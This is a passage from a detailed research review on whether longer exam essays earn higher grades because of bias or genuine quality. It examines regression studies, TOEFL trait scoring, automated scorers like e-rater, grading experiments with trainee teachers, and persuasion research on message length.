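Typing speed doesn't seem to explain the link. Above the Law's *Final Exam Advice for 1Ls* (2016) quotes the *Speed Matters* team's finding that longer answers got higher grades regardless of how fast students typed. The team interpreted this to mean that students who read and analyze quickly have more time left to write. So length on these exams may well be a sign of fluency in legal thinking. The finding doesn't show whether a lawyer's competence depends on doing this work in three hours.

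The professors still had doubts about their own grading. Augustine-Adams and colleagues thought that length most often reflected mastery of the material, but wrote that their approach "may overreward exam length." Reeves quotes a member of the *Speed Matters* team as saying it was hard for a professor to give no extra points for another three or four pages. That comes close to admitting judgment bias in favor of length, though one professor's remark doesn't show how often it happens.

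### Where extra length stops helping

A correlation between length and grades is a single number for the whole range of lengths. It could come mainly from very short answers, whose writers ran out of time or had little to say, while length made no difference among the rest.

The GCSE results partly fit this. According to Cambridge Assessment's *How much do I need to write to get top marks?* (2018), nearly every essay of fewer than 200 words got a U, a fail, and marks stopped rising with length beyond 700 words. But 700 words is a lot to write in 45 minutes. The median was 694 words for students with an A*, the top grade, and 450 for those with an E, the lowest passing grade. So the link held over most of the range of lengths students wrote, and leaving out the very short essays would weaken it but not remove it.

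At A level the curve flattened at about 1,300 words per essay, again well above the average of just over 1,000. There were exceptions to the link between length and grades. One A level student filled an 11-page booklet and four extra ones and got an E. Tes' *Revealed* reports that nine essays of under 400 words on the GCSE paper earned an A*, while two of more than 1,200 words got a C.

Volokh repeatedly recalculated the correlation between exam length and grade, each time leaving out the shortest remaining exam. The correlation fell steadily from .60 and was about zero once he had removed the shorter half of the exams.

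Part of that fall is due to range restriction, since leaving out half the class also narrows the spread of lengths. If lengths followed a bell curve and the link were a straight line, removing the shorter half would reduce a correlation of .60 to about .41. With 40 exams left, a result near zero would be unlikely if the true value were .41, so the link does seem to have flattened. There could still be a weak link, because 40 exams are too few to distinguish a correlation of .2 from zero.

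Volokh's total score also included the multiple-choice questions, and students who spent longer on the essay had less time for those. When he used the essay score alone, the flattening didn't begin until the 50th of the 81 exams. Essay length was almost unrelated to the multiple-choice score, with a correlation of .12 for the whole class. The correlation would probably be higher if the long essays came mainly from students who knew more law, but this is weak evidence because the two parts competed for time and there were few multiple-choice questions.

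Grades may plateau because graders reward development, and a student who has covered the question gains nothing by continuing. Graders may also reward how long an essay looks but barely notice the difference between 1,200 and 1,300 words. A maximum score can also flatten the curve, because good essays can't be marked any higher, but this doesn't explain the GCSE result, since Tes reports that even the longest essays averaged less than an A*. Development is the most natural explanation for literature and law exams. However, the plateau doesn't rule out a bias toward length among essays too short to reach it, which most of the students wrote.

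The plateau may also help explain Perelman's comparison. At about 15 words a minute, the pace of the GCSE students with an A*, an SAT taker could write only 375 words in 25 minutes. In the Ohio study, which used the SAT's time limit, the longest group of papers still scored higher than the next longest. A 25-minute limit may stop most students while another paragraph would still improve the essay. With several hours or days, more of them would reach the point where further length adds nothing, and the correlation would fall even with the same graders and standards.

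## Statistical separation of length from writing ability

Changing a test's time limit also changes much else about the test, so comparing exams with different time limits can't settle why longer essays score higher. Another approach is to keep the test the same and control for writing ability, which should remove any advantage that longer essays have only because better writers wrote them.

Suppose strong students write about 400 words and score 5, and weak students write about 200 words and score 3. Suppose also that length makes no difference within either group, so a strong student's 450-word essay does no better than a 350-word one. Longer essays will still score higher across the whole class.

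Ability comes in more than two levels, so researchers use regression, a method that finds the weighted combination of length and ability that best predicts scores. Each weight, or coefficient, shows how many standard deviations the predicted score rises when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. The coefficients follow a simple rule:

length's coefficient alone = length's coefficient with ability controlled + (ability's coefficient × correlation between ability and length)

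The bracketed term is the share of the link between length and grades that is due to ability. If more able students wrote more and graders ignored length, the term before the brackets would be zero.

### Essays on what makes a good teacher

Fleckenstein and colleagues made this comparison with 2,722 eleventh-grade students at academic-track schools in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to type an English essay answering a TOEFL question about whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than knowledge of the subject. The instructions listed ideas, organization and correct language among the qualities that would count, and asked students to use as much of the time as possible.

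Students wrote essays at the start and end of a school year. The 2,389 usable essays averaged 311 words, and two trained raters at the Educational Testing Service scored each one from 0 to 5. Fleckenstein and colleagues measured English proficiency by combining the students' school grades, reading and listening tests, and answers to five questions about how well they thought they wrote in English.

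The correlation between proficiency and length was only .36. The table shows the results of predicting scores from proficiency, from length, and from both. Every prediction also used country, gender, general cognitive ability and time of year.

| Predictors | Length coefficient | Proficiency coefficient | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency | | .65 | 38% |
| Length | .59 | | 40% |
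| Both | .41 | .56 | 62% |

Controlling for proficiency reduced the length coefficient from .59 to .41. The rule above gives a coefficient of about .61 without that control (.41 + .56 × .36), and the background variables account for the small difference from .59. Proficiency therefore accounted for only about a third of the link between length and score.

Before adjusting for proficiency, essays with 100 more words scored about 0.52 points higher on the 0-to-5 scale. Between equally proficient students, the difference was about 0.36 points. That is half a standard deviation of the scores, which is a lot for students whose English is supposedly equally good.

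Length explained a further 24 percent of the variance in scores once proficiency was in the model. If length were only a sign of proficiency, adding it would have improved the predictions only slightly. Students also wrote slightly shorter essays at the end of the year, after months more of English lessons, although that correlation was only −.08.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the appropriate-heuristic reading, in which longer essays score higher because their writers know more English. Fleckenstein and colleagues thought the results could support judgment bias, but they were cautious, mainly because of how they had measured proficiency.

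### What the proficiency measure leaves out

None of the four measures was a test of writing. Fleckenstein and colleagues estimated what the measures had in common, and this estimate was more closely related to the students' opinion of their own writing (.73) and their English grade (.67) than to listening (.51) and reading (.42).

A student can understand English very well and still be slow to plan an argument or find an example. A classmate who is equally good at English but better at composing under time pressure will probably write an essay that is both longer and better. Because the regression accounts for English proficiency but not for composing skill, it attributes the difference in their grades to length.

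One might suspect that the researchers measured the right ability too roughly. Their own figures make that unlikely to be the whole story. Imagine a single ability that explains everything, so that length, score and measured proficiency are each imperfect signs of it and have no other connection. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their separate correlations with ability. It follows that:

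(correlation of score with ability)² = (score–length × score–proficiency) ÷ length–proficiency

Score correlated with length at about .6. It also correlated with proficiency at about .6, since proficiency and the background variables together explained only 38 percent of the variance. These figures give .6 × .6 ÷ .36 = 1, so the scores would have to measure ability perfectly. They clearly didn't, because the two raters often disagreed. Their agreement was .67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

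So something besides general English ability connected length with scores. Graders may have rewarded length, but the connection could also have come from a skill specific to writing, a question that suited some students, or differences in effort. The students were taking part in a research project, and someone who didn't much care about the result could stop early and write a worse essay, however good their English was.

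Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that later studies control for knowledge of grammar and vocabulary, or for how well students write in their first language. Another option is to control for students' scores on the other essays they wrote for the project. This would measure writing directly, but if graders were biased toward length, students who habitually write a lot would have inflated scores on those essays too. Controlling for those scores would then hide some of the bias.

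Even a perfect measure of writing ability couldn't account for a person writing better on some days than on others. Fleckenstein and colleagues followed this study with an experiment on essays that had been scored as equal in quality.

### Separate scores for separate traits

Analytic scoring offers a different test, because a bias toward length should affect even the scores for spelling and punctuation.

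*Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) examined 930 essays, half on whether history and literature matter more than science and mathematics, and half on children who spend much of their time practicing sports. The essays already had holistic scores from the original test. New raters scored them for six traits: development, organization, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and usage, and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation).

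The researchers then removed length from the correlations. They predicted each score from the number of words and its square, and compared what was left over, meaning how far each essay scored above or below what was usual for its length. These are called partial correlations. The results for the first question were:

| Trait | Correlation with word count | Correlation with holistic score | Same, with length removed |
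|---|---|---|---|
| Development | .88 | .88 | .35 |
| Organization | .80 | .85 | .35 |
| Vocabulary | .84 | .90 | .50 |
| Sentence variety | .79 | .87 | .49 |
| Grammar and usage | .75 | .83 | .47 |
| Mechanics | .60 | .72 | .40 |

The adjustment also weakened the correlations between trait scores. Across both questions, these ranged from .66 to .89 before the adjustment and from .15 to .69 after it. Lee and colleagues concluded that the high correlations were "largely attributable to the impact of essay length."

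For 400 of the 465 essays on each question, one group of raters scored development and organization, and a different group scored the other four traits. Development and grammar correlated at .77 on both questions, and this fell to .29 once length was removed. Because different people scored the two traits, the correlation is less likely to come from raters giving an essay they liked high scores for everything. Either the essays were good or bad at both, or the two groups of raters responded separately to length.

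Adjusting for length can't separate the effect of length from the effect of fluency. Someone who is fluent in English will tend to write a long essay with a developed argument and few mistakes, and so get high scores on all six traits. Removing the effect of length also removes part of the effect of fluency. The partial correlations would look much the same if fluency caused both the length and the scores, so they don't justify the word "impact", which suggests that length caused the scores.

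### Development and mechanics

Development had the strongest link with length of any trait, as the appropriate-heuristic reading predicts, because reasons and examples take up space. But the link was remarkably strong, with word count accounting for 77 percent of the variance in development scores. Some of the remaining variance was disagreement between raters. On the first question, the published figures imply that about 88 percent of the variance reflected consistent differences between essays, so word count accounted for nearly nine tenths of that consistent variance.

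Real development probably doesn't follow length that closely, since some writers repeat themselves and others make two good points in a few lines. Raters may, at least sometimes, have used length as a substitute for judging development.

Two features of the study exaggerate the link, though. Lee and colleagues deliberately included many very good and very bad essays, which strengthens correlations. They also told the raters to give essays of fewer than about 90 words the lowest score on every trait, because such essays contain too little to judge. If lengths followed a bell curve, about one essay in eight got these scores simply for being short.

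The holistic scores correlated with word count at .89 and .90, even more strongly than the trait scores did. The rule in this study's instructions to raters can't explain that, because the holistic scores came from the original test. The unusual mix of essays probably explains part of it.

Mechanics had the weakest link with length, at .60 on one question and .67 on the other. Both figures are still far above the .09 for grammar and spelling in the study of primary school pupils.

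The difference may be because TOEFL takers are writing in a foreign language. Those who know it well are likely to write more and make fewer mistakes, while a seven-year-old who writes a long story in their own language may spell no better than a classmate who writes a short one.

E-rater, the Educational Testing Service's scoring program, also counted mechanical errors per word in the 930 essays. The correlations that Lee and colleagues published imply that longer essays had fewer errors per word, with a correlation of a little over .4. A rater's general impression of an essay can't affect the program's count, so raters who gave longer essays higher scores for mechanics were at least partly right. The program misses some errors and flags some correct phrases, so the true correlation may be higher.

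Length is therefore a better sign of skill for foreign-language writers than the primary-school result would suggest. The development scores are harder to defend because the study had no measure of development independent of the raters.

### Programs that imitate graders

Automated essay scoring is another way to study what graders reward. Developers typically take a few hundred essays that people have scored, measure many features of each, and find the combination that best reproduces the human scores. The program doesn't understand the essays, so if it can reproduce the scores from something as crude as length, much of the information in those scores can be obtained without reading the essays.

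Ellis Page introduced the first such system, Project Essay Grade, in 1966. According to Attali and Burstein, he showed at the time that an automated rater's scores were indistinguishable from those of human raters. Page and a colleague later distinguished between "trins," the intrinsic qualities that graders care about, such as diction and fluency, and "proxes," the measurable approximations a computer uses instead. Length is an easy prox to measure and, for timed essays, a very effective one.

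The 53 percent figure for the TOEFL, which Fleckenstein and colleagues attribute to Chodorow and Burstein, is for length alone. Chodorow and Burstein also compared two versions of e-rater. The 1999 version explained little beyond what length predicted. The 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on how complex and varied the vocabulary was.

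The first of these findings changes how earlier claims about e-rater should be read. In 1999, Burstein and Chodorow reported in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* that e-rater agreed with human readers about 92 percent of the time, as often as human readers agreed with each other. That figure presumably counts scores one point apart as agreement, because exact matches are much rarer, as they were for the Delaware students' SAT essays.

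By that standard, a word counter would do very well. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of one point and word count explains 53 percent of their variance. Scores predicted from word count would then have a typical error of √(1 − .53), or about 0.69 points. After rounding to a whole score, a prediction would be two or more points off only if its error exceeded 1.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens about 3 percent of the time, so the word counter would come within one point of a human grader on about 97 percent of essays.

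A program that measured vocabulary and content predicted the graders' scores better than a word count did, so the graders weren't rewarding only length. Lee and colleagues similarly found that, among essays of the same length, those with longer words got higher holistic scores (a partial correlation of .38), as did those with fewer mechanical errors per word (.30).

Length also didn't explain why people with different native languages got different scores. Chodorow and Burstein compared Spanish, Arabic and Japanese speakers. Even with length controlled, scores from human readers and the 2001 version of e-rater differed between the three groups in the same pattern.

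### Why a program can exaggerate the graders' bias

A program that imitates human graders can use only what its developers know how to measure, and length can stand in for everything else. A large weight on length in the best program therefore doesn't show that graders give length the same weight.

The rule from the start of this section shows how. Suppose graders raise an essay's score by 0.5 standard deviations for each standard deviation of argument quality and by 0.2 for each standard deviation of length, and that argument quality and length correlate at .6. A program that can't measure argument quality will give length a weight of 0.2 + 0.5 × .6 = 0.5. This weight makes the program's predictions as accurate as possible, but it is 2.5 times the weight the graders themselves give to length.

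Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study of essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of school achievement. In that study, statistically fitted models from e-rater, an automated scoring program, gave length even more weight than human raters did. Barkaoui and Woodworth point out that such programs can't measure whether the content makes sense or how good the argument is. They cite Chodorow and Burstein's finding that human raters responded to features of the writing that e-rater didn't detect. They also cite a study of Criterion, a writing service built on e-rater, in which content accounted for only 1 to 6 percent of the variance in scores.

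So the success of scoring programs is weaker evidence of bias than it may look. It confirms that length predicts human scores very well, which the correlations had already shown, but the weight a program gives to length is a poor guide to the weight graders give it.

### Development as words per element

The version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein described in 2006 had no separate feature for word count, and they tried to choose features that were fairly independent of length. Two of the features still reflected length.

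The program first divided an essay into discourse elements, such as an introduction, a thesis, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. It then scored organization by comparing these elements with those of a minimal five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, a conclusion and three main points with support. A fourth main point did not raise the organization score. The program based its development score on the average number of words per element.

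The trouble is that multiplying these two quantities gives the length of the essay:

number of elements × average words per element = total words

An essay with eight elements averaging 40 words has 320 words. If its author adds a ten-word sentence to each element, the average rises to 50 and the total to 400. The measure of development increases by a quarter, whether the new sentences contain evidence or repeat what the essay has already said.

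Organization and development generally had the largest weights in the models that Attali and Burstein fitted to human scores, while the two features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question averaged only 15 percent of the total weight. Perelman cites a 2008 study by Attali and Powers in which organization and development together were so closely related to word count that the researchers could use word count instead.

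In the data from Lee and colleagues, the average length of an element was a poor measure of what people mean by development. It correlated at only .24 with the raters' development scores, compared with .88 for total word count. After controlling for total length, the correlation was −.15, so among equally long essays, those with longer elements tended to have slightly lower development scores. Lee and colleagues recommended finding a better measure of the depth of development.

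Longer essays also gained a smaller advantage from how e-rater counted errors. Four features measured errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style, each based on the number of errors divided by the number of words. Many essays had no errors of a given kind, which caused statistical problems, so the developers added one to every count. This gave an error-free essay of 100 words a rate of one error per 100 words, and an error-free essay of 400 words a quarter of that rate. The adjustment is defensible, since 400 words without a mistake are better evidence of accuracy than 100, but it prevented short error-free essays from getting full credit for accuracy.

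### Agreement and validity

Perelman quotes Attali and Burstein's warning about programs that look only at length, and he thinks it also applies to their own program, e-rater. He believes e-rater's scores depend largely on length, and that a "horde of rambling unconnected sentences does not develop an idea," however long it is.

They also disagree about how test makers should have responded. Attali and Burstein designed features that they thought corresponded better to qualities of writing, and looked for evidence beyond agreement on single essays. Perelman thinks the strong link with length should have made test makers doubt the short timed essay itself.

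He is right that the development feature measured something quite different from what its name suggests. But he goes too far in claiming that automated scoring succeeds "almost entirely" because of length, since the 2001 version of e-rater predicted human scores significantly better than its length-dependent predecessor. The Educational Testing Service's own studies support a milder criticism, that length was the strongest single predictor of human scores and that some features presented as signs of quality partly measured length.

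Attali and Burstein's main new evidence came from nearly 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12 who had each written two essays on different questions. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at .59, and the average of two human scores did so at .58. The program was therefore about as consistent as a pair of graders. They then compared the program's score on one essay with the human score on the other. That correlation must have been about .57, which is nearly as high as either method's correlation with itself. After a standard correction for inconsistency, they estimated that the two methods would correlate at .97 if both were perfectly reliable:

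.57 ÷ √(.59 × .58) ≈ .97

They took this as evidence that e-rater and human graders measure virtually the same thing. That seems right, but it doesn't show that what they measure is writing ability. Some students probably write long essays whatever the question. If e-rater and the graders both rewarded length, those students would get high scores from e-rater on one essay and from the graders on another, and the correlation would still be high.

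Comparing test scores with writing that students did elsewhere is a better check, because that writing doesn't share the test's time limit or graders. Attali and Burstein mention a study by Powers and others that did this with e-rater. Human scores correlated somewhat better with the outside evidence than e-rater's did. The graders apparently noticed something about the students' writing that e-rater missed, but they could still have given longer essays too much credit.

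## Experiments that compare short and long essays of equal quality

Experiments can remove the effect of writers' good and bad days, which statistical controls can't, because the researchers choose what the graders read. If graders score a long essay higher than an equally good short one, the length must have caused the difference, though such pairs of essays are hard to find.

### Why length is hard to change by itself

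The experiment that Kobrin and colleagues proposed needs two essays with the same topic and examples but different lengths. Suppose a student argues that people learn more from failure than from success, and writes, "My uncle lost his restaurant and then retrained as a nurse." A researcher could lengthen this to "My uncle lost his restaurant because he was too proud to ask for help with the accounts. When he retrained as a nurse, he asked about everything he didn't understand." The example is the same, but the longer version explains what the uncle learned, so it supports the argument better.

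The researcher could instead write, "My uncle, who is my mother's brother, lost the restaurant that he owned, and then, after losing it, he retrained as a nurse." This version adds almost nothing except words, and it is worse writing. Shortening an essay also changes its quality, because cutting an example removes evidence and cutting needless words improves the style. A grader who cares only about quality may therefore have good reason to score the short and long versions differently.

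Other features are easier to change separately. *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* varied the spelling in four real essays by learners of English. Worse spelling led 51 trainee teachers to give lower ratings for almost every characteristic, not just spelling. A student's apparent gender is even easier to change. In *Judging Students' Texts in a Digital Research Tool*, Strahl, Kilian and Möller (2025) changed only the name above a text. Their 117 trainees gave texts of medium quality an average of 3.24 out of 5 under a girl's name and 2.80 under a boy's, but showed no such preference for weak or strong texts. Changing the number of words in an essay always changes the text itself, while larger handwriting or wider line spacing would only make the essay look longer.

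### Two earlier studies of teachers

In 2020, Fleckenstein and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of how length affects the overall grades teachers give, and both found that longer texts got higher grades. Birkel and Birkel (2002) compared short, medium and long texts with few or many spelling errors. Osnes reported effects of handwriting and length in a chapter of a 1995 German collection on grading. The chapter's title mentions handwriting and errors but not length, so length may not have been its main subject.

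In Birkel and Birkel's 2002 study, 88 primary school teachers graded four essays of different quality by fourth-grade pupils without any scoring criteria, according to Eckes in *Facetten des Sprachtestens*. Birkel and Birkel mainly wanted to know whether teachers still disagreed as much as in a well-known 1965 study, and found that they did. On the German scale, where 1 is the best grade, 51 teachers gave the third essay a grade close to 3, but one gave it a 1 and two gave it a 5. Behrens and Krelle (2011), in *Schülertexte beurteilen im Licht von Bildungsstandards, Kompetenzrastern und Unterrichtsalltag*, list length among the causes of such unreliable grading, along with errors in grammar and spelling.

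It is unclear from these accounts whether length alone made the difference. Birkel and Birkel may have prepared several versions of each essay, since three lengths combined with few or many errors make six kinds of text and there were only four essays. If they lengthened a story by adding events and details, the long version may have been a better story. If they compared the four essays as the children wrote them, length and quality varied together, and the result is no stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation.

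The teachers' disagreement is also a reason to use many graders. Their grades for the third essay had a standard deviation of about 0.72 of a grade. If each teacher graded one version of a single essay, a researcher would need about 130 teachers per version, by the usual formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a quarter-grade difference between a short and a long version. Having each teacher grade several essays reduces that number, but no teacher should see two versions of the same essay, because that would make the purpose of the experiment obvious.

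### Eighty-four trainees and 45 essays

Fleckenstein and colleagues looked for real essays that had the same score but different lengths, instead of rewriting essays. From the TOEFL essays in their first study, they kept those that had received a 2, a 3 or a 4 from both expert raters, removed those of very unusual length, and divided the remaining 1,308 into thirds by length. The short essays had up to 261 words, the medium ones 262 to 318, and the long ones at least 319.

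| Expert score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 147 | 33 | 15 |
| 3 | 260 | 299 | 204 |
| 4 | 22 | 110 | 218 |

The researchers then chose five essays from each of the nine groups. They matched word counts within each length category as closely as they could, so a short essay that scored 2 was about as long as a short essay that scored 4. This gave them 45 essays in which length and expert score were unrelated.

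The graders were 84 students at a university in northern Germany who were training to teach English. None had rated essays like these before. Each had 15 minutes to look through nine essays, one from every group, and then rated them in random order using the same scoring guide as the experts. Trainees who judged as the experts did would give short and long essays the same average rating.

| Expert score | Short | Medium | Long |
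|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| Average | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees largely agreed with the experts about which essays were good, giving averages of 1.81, 3.01 and 3.77 to essays that the experts had scored 2, 3 and 4. But they also rated shorter essays higher, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Most of the difference came from the weak essays, where short ones scored 0.84 points more than long ones, compared with 0.19 points among the medium and strong essays.

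Overall, length made a difference of 0.41 points, about a fifth of the 1.96-point difference between essays scored 2 and essays scored 4. That ratio depends on which essays the researchers chose, because comparing 3s with 4s would have shown a smaller effect of quality. The published effect size for length, 0.94, compares the average difference with how much trainees varied in their response to length. The College Board calculated its effect size for reaching the second page by dividing by the spread of the ratings instead, which would give about 0.3 here.

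The result also depends on a small number of essays. Each group had only five, and each essay got about 17 ratings. The published significance tests allow for the chance that other trainees would have rated differently, but not that other essays would have been rated differently. If fair ratings of essays with the same expert score typically vary by half a point, the averages for 15 short and 15 long essays would typically differ by about 0.18 points just because of which essays the researchers picked. The observed difference of 0.41 points is more than twice that, so the choice of essays probably doesn't explain all of it. It could easily explain smaller differences, such as strong essays of medium length doing worse than both short and long ones.

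### Why equal scores may not mean equal quality

Fleckenstein and colleagues used expert scores to decide which essays were equally good, although their first study had suggested that those experts might reward length. They called this the experiment's most important limitation.

Suppose the experts add half a point for every 100 words above 300 and take off half a point for every 100 words below. Here are two essays to which they would give the same score:

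| | 200-word essay | 400-word essay |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Experts' adjustment for length | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Expert score | 3 | 3 |
| Rating from an unbiased reader | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Rating from a reader with half the experts' bias | 3.25 | 2.75 |

The experiment would treat these essays as equal, but the short one is better by a full point. An unbiased reader would therefore seem prejudiced against long essays. So would the reader in the last row, who gives extra credit for length, but less than the experts do.

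If the experts' reward for length is constant, the experiment measures the following:

rating of long essay − rating of short essay = (trainees' reward for length − experts' reward for length) × difference in length

The negative result shows that the trainees gave length less weight than the experts did. The experiment can't show how much weight either group gave it or how much they should have given it.

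Chance errors in the expert scores more likely weakened this result than produced it. Only 15 of the 437 long essays had a 2, compared with 147 of the 429 short ones. Both experts probably happened to underrate some of those 15 long essays, so new raters should tend to give them slightly more than a 2. The trainees gave the ones they saw an average of 1.49. Similarly, the experts probably happened to overrate some of the 22 short essays with a 4, yet the trainees gave the ones they saw an average of 3.95. The trainees may therefore have differed from the experts even more than the table shows.

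Expert bias could explain a difference about as large as the one observed. In the first study, equally proficient students got about 0.36 points more per 100 extra words. If lengths followed a bell curve, the average short essay would have been about 145 words shorter than the average long one. The 45 chosen essays were probably somewhat closer in length, because the researchers matched each column to its rarest group. If the difference was between 100 and 145 words, the whole 0.36 points was bias, and the trainees had no bias, they would have rated short essays 0.36 to 0.52 points higher than long ones; the observed difference was 0.41.

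However, the gap was large among the weak essays and small elsewhere, whereas a constant reward for length would have produced the same gap at every level of quality. The 0.36 points may also include real differences in quality that the measure of proficiency missed. If the experts were right to reward length, the trainees marked long essays down by 0.41 points without good reason. The overall average fits both explanations.

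### Were the trainees or the experts right?

Fleckenstein and colleagues mostly sided with the experts. They thought it implausible that inexperienced teachers would be less biased than highly trained raters, and argued that expert scores, even if flawed, are the best available measure of writing quality. They concluded that the experts' preference for longer essays is at least partly an appropriate heuristic, and that teachers would generally judge better if they used it too.

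This argument is weak, because training can teach a bias as well as remove one. The researchers wrote that these experts' training for five-paragraph essays "included a keen appreciation of text length." They also cited two comparisons in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did. They noted that even developers of language programs use expert scores as their reference, but this practice doesn't show that the scores are right.

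Their explanation of the trainees' behavior is more convincing. They suggested that many language teachers believe foreign-language writing is mainly about avoiding mistakes, and that longer texts contain more of them. Suppose a weak writer makes one mistake every 15 words and a strong writer makes one every 60. Going from 240 to 360 words would raise the weak writer's total from 16 to 24, but the strong writer's only from 4 to 6. A trainee who reacted to the number of mistakes would therefore penalize length mainly in weak essays, which is where the trainees rated long essays much lower. The trainees in the spelling experiment also let mistakes influence their ratings of other characteristics.

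If this explanation is right, the trainees were biased too. The two weak essays in this example have the same rate of mistakes, so it would be unfair to give the longer one a lower score for having more mistakes in total. But the explanation doesn't fit all the results. Weak essays lost 0.72 points between short and medium length and only another 0.12 between medium and long, though the number of mistakes should keep rising with length. Medium-quality essays should also have lost more than strong ones, and they didn't. The trainees could highlight passages as they read, so researchers could test the explanation by checking whether trainees who highlighted more mistakes also gave long essays lower ratings.

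The trainees may also have misunderstood the task. German school exams usually allow closer to 90 minutes than 30 for an argumentative essay, and trainees used to that may not have realized that writing 350 words of English in half an hour is an achievement. But the scoring guide rewarded organization, development, examples and accurate language, not writing speed, so a trainee who ignored speed could have been following the guide correctly.

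Alternatively, the experiment itself may have discouraged trainees from using length. In the full collection, half of the long essays had a score of 4 and only 3 percent had a 2. But each trainee's set of nine included three long essays with scores of 2, 3 and 4, and three short essays with the same scores. A trainee who looked through all nine first could have noticed that length didn't predict quality. The same trainee might still use length to judge ordinary exam essays, where it would usually help.

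Correlations from the first study allow a rough check on how useful the experts' habit was. Expert scores correlated at about .6 with length and at about .6 with students' English proficiency, and length correlated with proficiency at .36. If one predicts proficiency from both score and length, the weight on length is proportional to

.36 − (.6 × .6) = 0

So if two essays have the same expert score, we can learn almost nothing more from their lengths about which writer knows more English. Taking points off the longer essay wouldn't make the scores a better guide to proficiency. This gives the researchers' conclusion some practical support, but it concerns the students' proficiency rather than the quality of their essays. A student with excellent English can write a long, repetitive essay, and a fair grader should mark it down.

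### What padded essays could show

Strahl and colleagues list text length among the irrelevant factors that influence how people assess texts. The only evidence they cite is Fleckenstein and colleagues and an earlier comparison of experienced and novice raters. Neither study changed the length of any essay, and in the experiment with trainees the shorter essays did better. Strahl and colleagues are therefore assuming that length is irrelevant, which researchers still dispute.

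Researchers could avoid the problem with expert scores by padding essays and comparing each padded version with its original. If the padding were only repetition and empty phrases, a higher average score for the padded versions would be strong evidence of judgment bias.

A lower score would be harder to interpret. Suppose graders add 0.3 points for an extra 100 words but take off 0.5 points for the clumsy style. The padded essay would score 0.2 points less than the original, and the graders would look fair even though they were biased toward length. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking other readers to judge isolated paragraphs of equal length from both versions. Those readers couldn't tell which essay was longer, so researchers could use their ratings to estimate roughly how much the padding had damaged the style. The readers would still miss repetition between paragraphs, so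 this estimate could be lower than the true penalty for padding.

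## Length as a cue for readers outside the classroom

Social psychologists have run experiments similar to the padding experiment, but to study persuasion rather than grading. Most of their readers were university students with no scoring guide and no training in judging texts, so they were more like crowdworkers than the SAT's readers were. The usual explanation of the results is that people judge a text by its content if they know and care enough about the subject, and otherwise rely on easier cues, such as its author or length.

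### The same arguments at two lengths

For *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985), Wood, Kallgren and Preisler gave 120 psychology students in Milwaukee the transcript of an invented interview in which a biology graduate student made three arguments against preserving the environment. Depending on the version, the arguments were either strong and cited sources such as the Wall Street Journal, or weak and relied on sources such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company.

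The researchers wrote each argument at two lengths. Three long arguments came to about 480 words, and three short ones came to 210 to 250. The long versions were wordier and more detailed, but students in a trial run rated both versions about equally strong and easy to understand.

A week or two earlier, the students had spent two minutes listing what they knew about preservation and two minutes listing what they had done about it. Wood and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by the number of items they listed. The table shows the students' opinions after reading, adjusted for their earlier opinions, on a scale from 1 (very favorable to preservation) to 15 (very unfavorable). The average before reading was 2.2, so a higher number means the interview persuaded them more.

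| Items listed | Long | Short | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| More than 6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Long interviews persuaded the least informed students 1.5 points more than short ones did, but length made little difference to the others. The most informed students found strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones. The least informed found weak arguments slightly more persuasive, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

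Wood and colleagues suggested that people learn from experience that convincing messages tend to be longer and more detailed, and so pick up a rule that length implies strength. A reader who knows the subject can check the arguments and doesn't need the rule. A hurried essay grader might use a similar rule for lack of time rather than knowledge.

The evidence that the effect of length depends on knowledge is weaker than the table suggests. Length had a statistically significant effect in only one group, but that doesn't show that the effect differs between groups. When the researchers tested directly for such a difference, the result was not significant. The effect was about 1.4 points larger in the least informed group than in the most informed one, but the published statistics are compatible with a difference anywhere from slightly below zero to 3 points.

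Wood and colleagues also measured students' knowledge instead of assigning it. In the trial run, students who could list more about preservation tended to care more about it (a correlation of .51), so the least informed students may have relied on length partly because they weren't interested. General ability or diligence is a less likely explanation, because how much students could list about a different topic, psychological research, didn't predict how far their opinions moved.

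### Changing one's mind and rating a text

An essay grader doesn't have to be persuaded of anything, so the part of the experiment closest to grading was the students' later rating of how strong, convincing, fair and carefully thought out the message was. On a combined 15-point scale, strong messages averaged 10.6 and weak ones 5.9. Long messages scored only about half a point more than short ones, and the difference was not significant.

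Even the least informed students could tell good arguments from bad. They rated strong messages 10.5 and weak ones 6.4, yet the strong messages did not change their opinions any more than the weak ones did. Wood and colleagues thought these students might have noticed superficial signs of strength, such as statistics and respectable sources, without being confident enough to act on them. Whatever the reason, a reader whose opinion depends on length may still give a fairly sensible rating when asked.

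That doesn't show that length has no effect on ratings. Given how much the students' ratings varied, the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 1.4 points.

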